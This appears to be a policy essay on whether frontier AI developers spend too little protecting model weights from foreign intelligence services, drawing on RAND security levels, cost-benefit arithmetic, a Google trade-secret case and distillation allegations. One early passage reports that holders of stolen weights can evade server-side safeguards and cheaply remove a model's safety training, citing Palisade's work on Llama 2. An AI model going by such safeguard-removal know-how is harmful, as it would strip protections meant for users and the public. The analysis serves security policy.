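# Why frontier AI developers underinvest in security against state attackers

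## State attackers, model weights and security levels

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Foreign intelligence services have obvious reasons to want the weights, and by most outside estimates, no developer could stop the most capable services from stealing them. Whether developers spend too little on preventing this, and if so why, depends on both computer security and incentives.

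### What a thief gets

A model learns by adjusting its weights, many billions of them, until its outputs fit the training data. The finished weights hold the result of that training. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation whose report set the terms of this debate, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival needs chips, data and algorithmic techniques to reproduce such weights, while a thief who has copied them needs only the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Architecture is harder to keep secret than weights because an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

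A thief who has a model's weights can get around the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as usage monitoring and account bans, run on the developer's servers and don't apply when the model runs elsewhere. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that these are often in the weights themselves. Anyone who holds the weights can train them further. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) described how his group at Palisade Research, a non-profit, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. He noted that Llama 2 was not a very capable model, but the method was ordinary further training, which is not specific to that model.

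A developer also cannot take back model weights once they leak. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into operational capacity (OC) classes, from OC1 to OC5, by the size of operation they can mount. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. Each also has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed to stop it.

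| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Other means | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None in place beforehand | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access | SL3 |
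| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people, including spies and specialists in break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

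An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company with valuable secrets should expect to be the target of one. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. A developer faces an OC5 operation only if its weights are among the things a great power most wants, which is roughly what people who worry about weight theft expect.

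Besides having more money, states are more likely than criminals to succeed with several methods of attack. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies, and then scored 38 methods for each class of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Getting a spy hired by the target scores 1 for criminals, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. Wiretapping scores 2, 4 and 5 for the same three classes. Bribery and tampering with a supplier's code or equipment already score 4 for criminals. Even a network with no outside connection gives limited protection against states, since gaining digital access to one scores 2 for a standard state operation and 4 for a top-priority one.

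These scores are for attacks on an imagined average technology company at SL1, well below any frontier developer, and "success" means only that a step brings the attacker closer to the weights. The experts also agreed much less about states than about criminals. The scores are therefore reasonably useful for identifying the kinds of attack a defence must meet, but they don't reliably indicate how likely an attack on a particular company is to succeed.

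RAND points out that a state reuses attack tools it has already paid for, so attacking one more target costs it far less than buying or developing the tools would. Analysts often use that full price, say $500,000 for a way into the Chrome browser, as the cost of an attack.

Supply chains limit how well a careful company can protect itself alone. Chinese state hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion. According to Ladish, they started with the less secure firms among the many that worked on the aircraft and moved on from there. The American government had strong reasons to protect those designs and still failed, so a successful theft is not in itself evidence that the victim spent too little on security.

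### From SL3 to SL5

The levels are cumulative. SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice done thoroughly, including multifactor authentication, prompt software updates, and encrypted weights that stay on servers and off laptops. At SL3 a company adds a programme against insider threats, and staff work with the weights through software that makes copying hard. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL4 on, RAND no longer relies on software for the critical jobs. For instance, hardware has to limit how fast data can leave.

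RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) makes SL3 a fairly concrete goal. It sets out 262 controls against 31 methods of attack, adapted from a catalogue maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. RAND considers the controls feasible within six to twelve months.

RAND defines SL5 cautiously. A system qualifies if its owner could make a believable case that it would stop most OC5 operations. State-proof security here means protection that is likely, but not guaranteed, to defeat such an operation, which corresponds roughly to SL5. The most detailed attempt to specify SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the frontier developers. The draft deals mainly with measures that take years to prepare.

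Its central idea is to develop, train and internally use the protected models on a physically separate network with no external connections. Inside that network the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. A physical limit on bandwidth at the enclave's boundary slows theft because the weights are so large. At one megabyte per second (an invented figure), two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to leak out, which gives defenders time to notice. Larger legitimate transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The buildings follow the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and only people with the highest of five grades of vetting may enter the sensitive areas unescorted.

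Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. They are also unsure whether any encrypted link between distant sites would withstand a state attack. If none would, training one model across several sites may become infeasible. They also identify a gap in commercial AI chips, whose makers leave physical attacks on the hardware out of their threat models.

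In 2024 RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that SL5 facilities for running finished models can be built today with proven technology. This only partly conflicts with the 2024 statement, because the 2026 design accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A frontier developer, by contrast, changes its models constantly, lets many researchers work on them and sells access over the internet. No one has yet demonstrated security that would withstand state attackers for that kind of business.

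### Where the developers stand

Public estimates of the developers' current security level come from a few well-connected people. Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in February 2024 that most of the companies were between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart put most of them at the end of SL2 and approaching a solid SL3. She thought that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4 and that some others were much further behind. The newest estimate, in the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, is that the frontier companies are at roughly SL3. The essay credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, a rule that only approved programs may run. It also credits Anthropic with limiting outgoing data, though Anthropic enforces those limits in the network and SL4 would require hardware. Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 security standard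 would stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

Together, the estimates describe a slow climb of perhaps half a level to one level in two years, with nobody near SL5, but they are informed guesses. Thiergart said of hers that nobody states these things publicly. No frontier developer publishes a security budget, and outsiders have few ways to check. All three authors also want more security, which may colour their reading, although a critic could have given a lower rating than the essay's SL3. The essay also cites some basic lapses. In April 2026, for example, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. They used the model and did not steal its weights, but the incident suggests that a single rating for a whole company hides weak spots.

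### What SL5 would cost

There is even less evidence on cost. In a talk two years before the first draft of an SL5 standard, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or AI division, but said he had no well-calibrated estimate. The other figure in circulation is that the necessary research might take as long as five years. Ladish attributed it to RAND but said he did not know enough to judge whether it was right. RAND itself was less specific in 2024, concluding that some of the efforts "may require years to implement."

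Later estimates are also in years, but are no more precise. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), written in a personal capacity by a member of the research organisation Apollo Research, estimates that the companies are at least several years away from even a minimal SL5. Part of the reason is that researchers use a lot of outside software, much of it written by lone volunteers. A company could write its own replacements, but new tools with few users tend to contain more undiscovered flaws than popular ones. The SL5 task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This target is a poor guide to how long the work would take if developers pursued it half-heartedly.

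Strict security also slows work. Fewer people are allowed to use the newest models, experiments wait for approval, and teams see less of each other's results. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that safety research may suffer more than other research, because so much of it consists of probing the most capable model available.

### What counts as underinvestment

A developer underinvests in security when it spends less than would be best once harm to everyone is counted. Judging this requires comparing costs with benefits, but RAND's scale measures only how strong an attacker a system can withstand. A low security level therefore does not show that a developer spends too little. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends the scale to research ideas, explicitly leaves it to others to judge whether a given level is worth its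 cost.

The comparison fits in one line. Let *c* be the extra cost of moving to a higher level, including the slower research, and let *d* be the amount by which the move lowers the probability of theft. Let *L* be the private loss, which is what the developer itself loses if a thief gets the weights, and *E* the external harm, the loss to everyone else. The move is worth making if

*c* < *d* × (*L* + *E*).

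A developer underinvests if it forgoes a security improvement that would reduce total expected harm by more than the improvement costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of theft from 50 to 20 percent. It is worth making if a theft would do more than about $33 billion of total harm. If the total harm were $20 billion, the developer would be right not to make the improvement. It would still be insecure, since a foreign intelligence service would have a 50 percent chance of getting the weights, but it would not be underinvesting.

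The value of *d* is disputed. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. On either view, *d* is close to zero for a move from SL3 to SL5, at least against the strongest states, and the money would be wasted. The claim that developers underinvest in security against state attackers therefore depends on a middle position, that SL5 is effective against these states and SL3 is not. Most of the people quoted above hold this position, but nobody has tested it in public.

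The charge that developers underinvest is easier to establish for security levels below SL5. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that a leading state that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists, so it matters who steals the model and how many do, as well as whether it is stolen at all. A developer that reached SL4 and still lost its weights to one great power would have kept them from many other attackers, which would probably make *E* smaller.

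## The case that self-interest already protects model weights

A developer that cared only about its own losses would still have reason to guard its weights. They are expensive to produce, and customers pay for access because they can't get the same model elsewhere. If the developer would lose enough from a theft, it will pay for good security on its own, and governments don't need to intervene.

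The inequality from the previous section shows what this view requires. A purely self-interested developer leaves out the external harm *E*, so it moves to a higher security level when

*c* < *d* × *L*.

Such a developer can make the right choice without caring about outsiders, as long as *L* is large. It makes the wrong choice only when the cost is above *d* × *L* but below *d* × (*L* + *E*). For the hypothetical $10 billion improvement in that section, self-interest is enough if the developer alone would lose more than about $33 billion. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* put OpenAI's valuation near $300 billion in mid-2025, so the prospect of losing about a ninth of that would be enough to justify the improvement.

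### The argument for leaving developers alone

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on ways to regulate AI security, sets out this argument before disputing it. The argument is that market and reputational incentives already push developers to protect their intellectual property and limit the harm their models might do. Several developers have published frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many have the money and technical skill to build those safeguards without government help.

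Even Ladish, who wants heavy government involvement, said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most of the best defensive security engineers work at technology companies, and that hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI too. A developer also knows how much a given restriction would hinder its researchers, which a regulator would have to guess.

Self-interest can protect weights only if protecting them is feasible and affordable. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that it is. He first points out that the files are large, so a limit on outgoing data, like the one in the draft SL5 standard, can slow a thief. He adds that almost nobody needs the file itself. Customers send questions and receive answers, and some train a customised version, while the weights stay where they are. Most of a developer's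 own researchers can work the same way.

Brundage compares weights to the private keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Billions of people rely on these keys every day, and their owners routinely keep them safe, even though a thief could do billions of dollars of damage with some of them. He would largely give up on protecting research ideas, because an employee can leave with them in his head. Concentrating on the weights makes *c* smaller and *d* larger, so a given private loss justifies more security. He wants to make stealing the weights much more expensive than recreating them, so that a rival might as well train its own model.

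The analogy is imperfect, because a private key has one fixed use while a developer keeps changing its models. Brundage also doesn't claim that companies will do all this unprompted. He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for some of the research, because a company that develops a better defence gets only part of the benefit.

### Security staff at Anthropic, new rules at OpenAI

Developers have spent more on security without being legally required to. In 2022, Anthropic's whole security team was Ladish and a colleague, both part-time. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people under a security chief with long experience at Google, and Ladish said it would soon double. Security may not have taken a larger share of Anthropic's effort, since the whole company was growing quickly, but a young company with no public disaster behind it still chose to hire a serious security team.

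A security team of a few dozen people was still small next to the state operations in RAND's attacker classes. The comparison is rough because a developer also benefits from its suppliers' security work, but its own team has to deal with many other attackers too.

OpenAI's tightening of security in 2025 is better evidence about motive, because press reports describe what hastened it. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people close to the company, that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive information and begun to vet staff more strictly. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which summarizes the newspaper's report, the work began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. Staff could discuss a project only with colleagues who had clearance for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI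 is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, to protect the weights.

OpenAI denied that any specific breach had prompted the changes and said that it was "investing heavily", without giving a figure. It had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek had not commented on the allegation. Fingerprint readers and offline servers don't stop a customer from collecting outputs, so the new measures didn't directly address the alleged distillation. More likely, OpenAI made the changes because a strong competing product made it more aware of how much it had to lose.

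OpenAI responded to a commercial threat with controls that would also hinder a spy, which supports the self-interest argument. One of these controls, keeping systems offline by default, is a small step towards the separate networks in the draft SL5 standard. But the threat that hastened the work came from a rival selling a product, and a state that steals weights may never sell one.

### What trade-secret law asks of an owner

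Trade secret law gives developers a further but limited reason to protect model weights. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if it is secret, has economic value because it is secret, and has had reasonable protection from its owner, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. An owner who neglected to protect the information loses the claim against the thief. *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*, from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the required measures as basic steps taken in good faith.

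The defendant in that trial was Linwei Ding, who worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The trade secrets in the charges included designs for chips and for the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, but not model weights. Ding pasted the material into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. A Google security manager testified that the pasting removed the information identifying the documents as Google's, according to *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026).

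Google had the defences of a careful large company. The indictment lists guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor authentication, a system that logged certain data transfers, automated checks for suspicious logins, and limits on network access from countries such as China. Staff signed confidentiality agreements and took security training. Prosecutors said that only employees whose jobs related to the trade secrets could open them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that Google labelled its confidential documents incoherently. The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts. To do so, it legally had to find Google's measures reasonable.

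Those measures had missed the first uploads for 19 months. Google noticed a new upload in December 2023, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his older network activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China.

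So a company can meet the legal test with defences that one engineer got around by copying and pasting. Google's list is mostly what RAND asks for at SL1 and SL2, with some of the insider monitoring that belongs to SL3. It has nothing like the hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND expects at SL4. Google may well have guarded its weights more closely than these documents, and a court might expect more of a company whose secret is worth billions. But a court is very unlikely to require that a company be able to withstand a foreign intelligence service before the law protects it against theft by an employee. The law therefore gives developers a reason to meet the test, but no reason to build stronger defences than it requires.

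### Which thieves the courts can reach

The law gave Google some protection against an employee like Ding. FBI agents seized his devices the day before his one-way flight to Beijing, and his lawyers said he never used, transferred or sold the documents. In September 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was. A court gave a Broadcom engineer eight months for taking trade secrets to a Chinese start-up, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. These sentences are short, but they would probably deter some engineers with careers to lose.

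Economic espionage is a separate and graver offence than theft of trade secrets, and it requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions in August 2026, even though he had ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasoning that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. Prosecutors had relied partly on Ding's application to a Chinese state talent programme, which he prepared months after the main uploads. The Justice Department is appealing.

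American courts have occasionally punished foreign intelligence officers. UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023) describes the case of Yanjun Xu, who was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2022. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, which suggests that such cases are rare. Hackers can work from their own country without coming within reach of an American court, and foreign states are largely immune from civil suits in the United States.

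Governments can also act outside the courts. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up and four other Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's AI progress had anything to do with stolen secrets. Sanctions can hurt a company that wants American customers or banks, but an intelligence service doesn't need either.

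### What a developer loses to a state

The size of *L* depends on the thief as well as on the weights. A rival that steals a model can take customers. Criminals may demand money or boast about the theft, as the hacking group Lapsus$ did in 2022 after it stole source code and the login details of 71,000 employees from the chipmaker Nvidia. An intelligence service that wants a model for its own hacking or weapons research has no reason to announce the theft or sell anything.

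A theft that nobody notices does no harm to a company's reputation. Ladish argues that most state attacks go undetected, citing leaked NSA target lists that contain many more victims than the public had heard about. In 2024 he said he expected that states had already stolen AI companies' weights. If he was right, no company has visibly suffered for it. Brundage makes the general point that a hidden breach could harm users and national security without hurting the company's finances or reputation.

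This matters most for the highest security levels, because most of what SL5 adds over SL3 is protection against states. The relevant *L* is therefore the loss from a theft by a state, which may be much smaller than the loss from a theft by a competitor. Suppose that a quiet theft by a state would cost a $300 billion developer 2 percent of its value, or $6 billion (the 2 percent is also invented). An improvement that lowers the chance of such a theft by 30 percentage points is then worth $1.8 billion to the developer, so a self-interested developer would not pay $10 billion for it.

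This reply's weak point is its assumption that states keep what they steal to themselves. China used stolen designs to help build a fighter that resembles the F-35. Brundage informally calls DeepSeek China's national champion in AI, and a government could pass stolen weights to such a company. The developer would then face a real competitor, and its private loss could be nearly as large as if a rival had stolen the weights. How long the loss lasted would depend on how quickly the stolen model went out of date. But selling the stolen model could expose the theft, which gives a state some reason to keep the model for official use.

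Mitch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They think market incentives may not be enough to protect model weights, particularly against highly capable states, because a company racing its competitors may treat security as a harmful delay.

### Ladish's estimate of the limit

Ladish thought that developers' own incentives might get them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but were very unlikely to get them to SL5, because SL5 is difficult and expensive and would disadvantage whichever company paid for it first.

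Attackers' methods overlap, which is another reason to expect self-interest to protect weights only up to about SL4. Criminals also use bribery and tamper with suppliers' code, so defenses against them make a spy's work harder too. Limits on outgoing data stop a disgruntled employee as well as a foreign agent. Up to about that level, a company that protects itself against other attackers also gets some protection against states. The separate networks, specially constructed buildings and top-grade vetting of SL5 add much less protection against a rival or a gang, so a developer that buys them is paying mainly to keep out a few governments.

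The leading developers' slow progress to roughly SL3 fits Ladish's judgment, but it is weak evidence for it. Even the SL5 task force hopes to reach SL5 only in 2028 or 2029, so a company working steadily towards SL5 would probably also be near SL3 today. Several of the companies had also made public promises about security, so self-interest was not the only pressure on them.

The companies' stated goals are more informative. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that some companies admitted they could not yet stop sophisticated state attackers but were gradually working towards it, while others did not even aim to. Those without that goal are behaving as Ladish predicted, though the companies working towards it might still prove him wrong.

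He could also be wrong if the numbers change. Brundage points out that nobody knows how cheap strong protection for weights could become, since so few people have tried to build it. Developers are becoming more valuable, which raises *L*. But if SL5 takes a fixed share of a company's budget, as Ladish guessed, its cost grows with the company. Stolen weights also become more valuable to the attacker. Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Brundage expected training runs to cost more than that soon, if they did not already. A state could then spend as much on stealing a model as Stuxnet cost and still pay less than the cost of training one.

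## The case that short-lived models do not repay state-proof security

A stolen model can take customers from its developer only until something equally good becomes cheap or free. If that happens within a few months, the private loss *L* is modest, and a developer that declines to pay for SL5 may have judged its own interests correctly. Someone who argues this way can grant that states can steal the weights and that a theft would cost the developer sales, and still hold that the loss ends too soon to justify the expense.

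### How quickly models lose their lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead from then to June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, and notes that several of these leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

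The new leading model often came from the same company as the one it replaced. OpenAI's o3-pro led for 58 days in 2025, until OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5 then led for 61 days, until GPT-5 Pro replaced it. OpenAI kept its lead throughout, but anyone who stole o3-pro in June would by August have had a worse model than the one OpenAI was selling.

A worse model can still win customers if it is cheap enough, and a thief has no training costs to recover. The time a model remains the best therefore understates how long a stolen copy would sell. The time it takes an open-weight model to catch up is a better guide, because after that anyone can download an equivalent. To measure this lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six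 if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes a similar estimate from DeepSeek, which put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Its earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so these estimates are no evidence that models are losing their value faster than they used to.

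Once an open-weight model catches up, developers compete largely on price. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that the models are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier, and that leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses with state support and offer prices that American developers struggle to match. A developer facing such competitors would soon lose much of its income from an ageing model even if nobody stole it.

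### A theft worth $2 billion, or less

These lags make it possible to put rough numbers on *L*. Take a developer that earns $4 billion a month, and suppose that a stolen copy of its model would take 10 percent of its sales for as long as the copy stayed competitive. Then

*L* = monthly sales × share lost × months of commercial life left.

With a six-month lag, a thief who starts selling one month after the model's release has five months left, and the developer loses $2 billion. With a four-month lag, a thief who starts after two months has two months left, and the developer loses $0.8 billion.

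The 10 percent is an assumption. The share would be zero if a state kept the model to itself, and perhaps above 10 percent if it passed the model to a large company. The developer might also have to cut prices for its remaining customers. But lost sales overstate lost profit, because the developer no longer pays for the computing power to serve the customers who leave.

An improvement that lowers the chance of this theft by 30 percentage points is worth $600 million to the developer in the five-month case and $240 million in the two-month case. Both sums are far below the $10 billion cost of the hypothetical improvement discussed earlier. Even if theft were certain without the improvement and impossible with it, the developer would gain at most $2 billion. But a $200 million programme that achieved the same 30-point reduction would be worth its cost in both cases. The short life of models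 is therefore a reason to spend modestly on security, but it does not justify neglecting it.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights, through distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using. The rival asks the model a very large number of questions and uses the answers as training data, along with the reasoning behind them where possible. Just Security describes distillation as an established and often legitimate technique that costs less than training from scratch.

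The most detailed public allegations are in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used grey-market proxies, or "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions. They also say automated systems switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Anthropic alone had earlier alleged more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Fox News reported.

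Distillation can begin as soon as a model goes on sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by September the agencies reported that Moonshot AI had used it to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI had distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year, when both models were at most a few months old.

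China disputes all this. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies claim only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it ordered them. At least one detail also looks wrong. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. This is a reason to be cautious about the details, though several American developers have made the same general accusation.

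If the accusation is broadly right, distillation lowers the return on guarding weights. The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports that the agencies believe distillation shortens development and reduces the need for computing power, electricity and basic research. A commercial rival with this option has less reason to risk a break-in. The developer also loses some sales to distilled models whether or not it protects its weights. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that it would lose 6 percent of its sales this way, and that a stolen copy would raise the total to 10 percent. The theft then adds only 4 percentage points, so the five-month loss it causes falls from $2 billion to $0.8 billion. Since weight security does nothing to stop distillation, such a developer might sensibly spend its next dollar on spotting suspicious accounts.

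But a distilled model is only a partial copy. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo qualified this by saying that the models appear comparable "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A distiller also gets only what the developer chooses to sell, and the developer can monitor its requests. The agencies recommend watching for accounts that run around the clock and subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, but a developer can't use such measures against a thief who already has the weights.

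Those defences could give developers more reason to protect their weights, because theft becomes more attractive as distillation gets harder. Models would probably also keep their commercial value for longer, since distillation is part of the reason that open-weight models catch up so quickly. However, RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) says that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distil.

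### What falling costs do to the number of acquirers

Once someone has demonstrated a capability, it becomes cheaper through distillation, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge. Sytsma's (2026) RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models the consequences for governments that want to keep dangerous capabilities away from untrustworthy actors.

Each actor in the model compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, so as the cost falls, more actors find it worth acquiring. The authorities will tolerate only some of these actors, so the number they have to keep out grows even if policy stays the same. Eventually, the authorities may be unable to sustain the enforcement this requires. Controls that raise the cost of acquisition delay this but may not prevent it.

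A calculation with invented numbers shows how long a control might delay an actor. If a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce and the cost halves every six months, an actor who values it at $125 million will wait 18 months. A control that doubles the cost adds six months to the wait. If the cost halves every three months, the same control adds only three months.

Sytsma's examples are export controls and rules on cloud access, but weight security has a similar effect. It closes off a cheap early route to a capability, so a would-be thief has to wait for another way to get it. Someone who doubts the value of SL5 can take this as confirmation that even perfect security only delays attackers. Sytsma thinks the delay is useful if people use it to build defences, especially controls on the other things an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm. Most of that benefit goes to people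 other than the developer, so it does little to raise *L*.

Higher costs also matter most to actors for whom the capability is barely worth acquiring. For a great power that gives frontier weights top priority, it is worth far more than it costs. Moderately better security might therefore deter many smaller actors but hardly slow the leading states. This gives a developer that counts only its own losses another reason to stop well short of SL5.

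### What a state gains in the meantime

The $2 billion calculation gives every month of a model's commercial life equal weight. An intelligence service would value the first months most, because few others have the capability and defenders have had little time to prepare. The House committees give an example from hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.AI) could build complete, working attacks on software flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier because it was too dangerous.

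A state that stole Mythos Preview at that point would have had it for about five months before anyone could download a comparable model. Spies who used it to break into a foreign network could keep their access after the model became obsolete. But the state's advantage in that kind of hacking would have lasted only those five months, so the external harm from a theft also shrinks with time. That harm may shrink more slowly than the developer's lost sales, though, and it may already be large when no loss appears in the sales figures.

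Unreleased models are a more serious problem for the argument from short life. Epoch notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and its figures cover only models with enough public test results. A rival can't distil a model that nobody sells, so it has no less expensive alternative to theft. A thief could also sell the model before its release as well as throughout its commercial life. In the earlier example, if the thief began selling three months before the planned release and the lag after release was six months, the thief would have nine months of sales and the developer would lose $3.6 billion. The share of sales lost might also be higher than 10 percent, because the stolen model would compete with the developer's older one.

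Stolen weights could benefit the thief's own research even after the model itself is out of date. If the weights can do much of the work of AI researchers, a thief can use them to build its next model sooner, and that benefit carries over into every later model. The size of this effect is uncertain. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this will speed up AI capabilities. The thief would also need enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas. Lawfare cites a Chinese technology blogger who said DeepSeek V4 was limited to text because the company was short of computing power and cash. That is thin evidence, but a company with such shortages would get less research out of stolen weights than the original developer does.

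### One security system, many models

A secure building or a hardware limit on outgoing data protects later models as well as the current one, so comparing the whole cost of SL5 with the loss from a single theft understates SL5's value.

The short life of each model matters much less once we account for repeated theft. A state that has found a way in can return for the next model with tools it has already paid for. If a stolen copy takes 10 percent of the developer's sales, and the state replaces it whenever the developer releases a better model, the developer keeps losing that 10 percent whether each model lasts five months or two. Rapid replacement does force the state to steal more often, which gives defenders more chances to notice.

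For the developer in the example, a continuing loss of 10 percent comes to $400 million a month. Lowering the chance of that loss by 30 percentage points is worth $120 million a month, so a $10 billion improvement would pay for itself in about seven years. If sales doubled each year, it would take three years.

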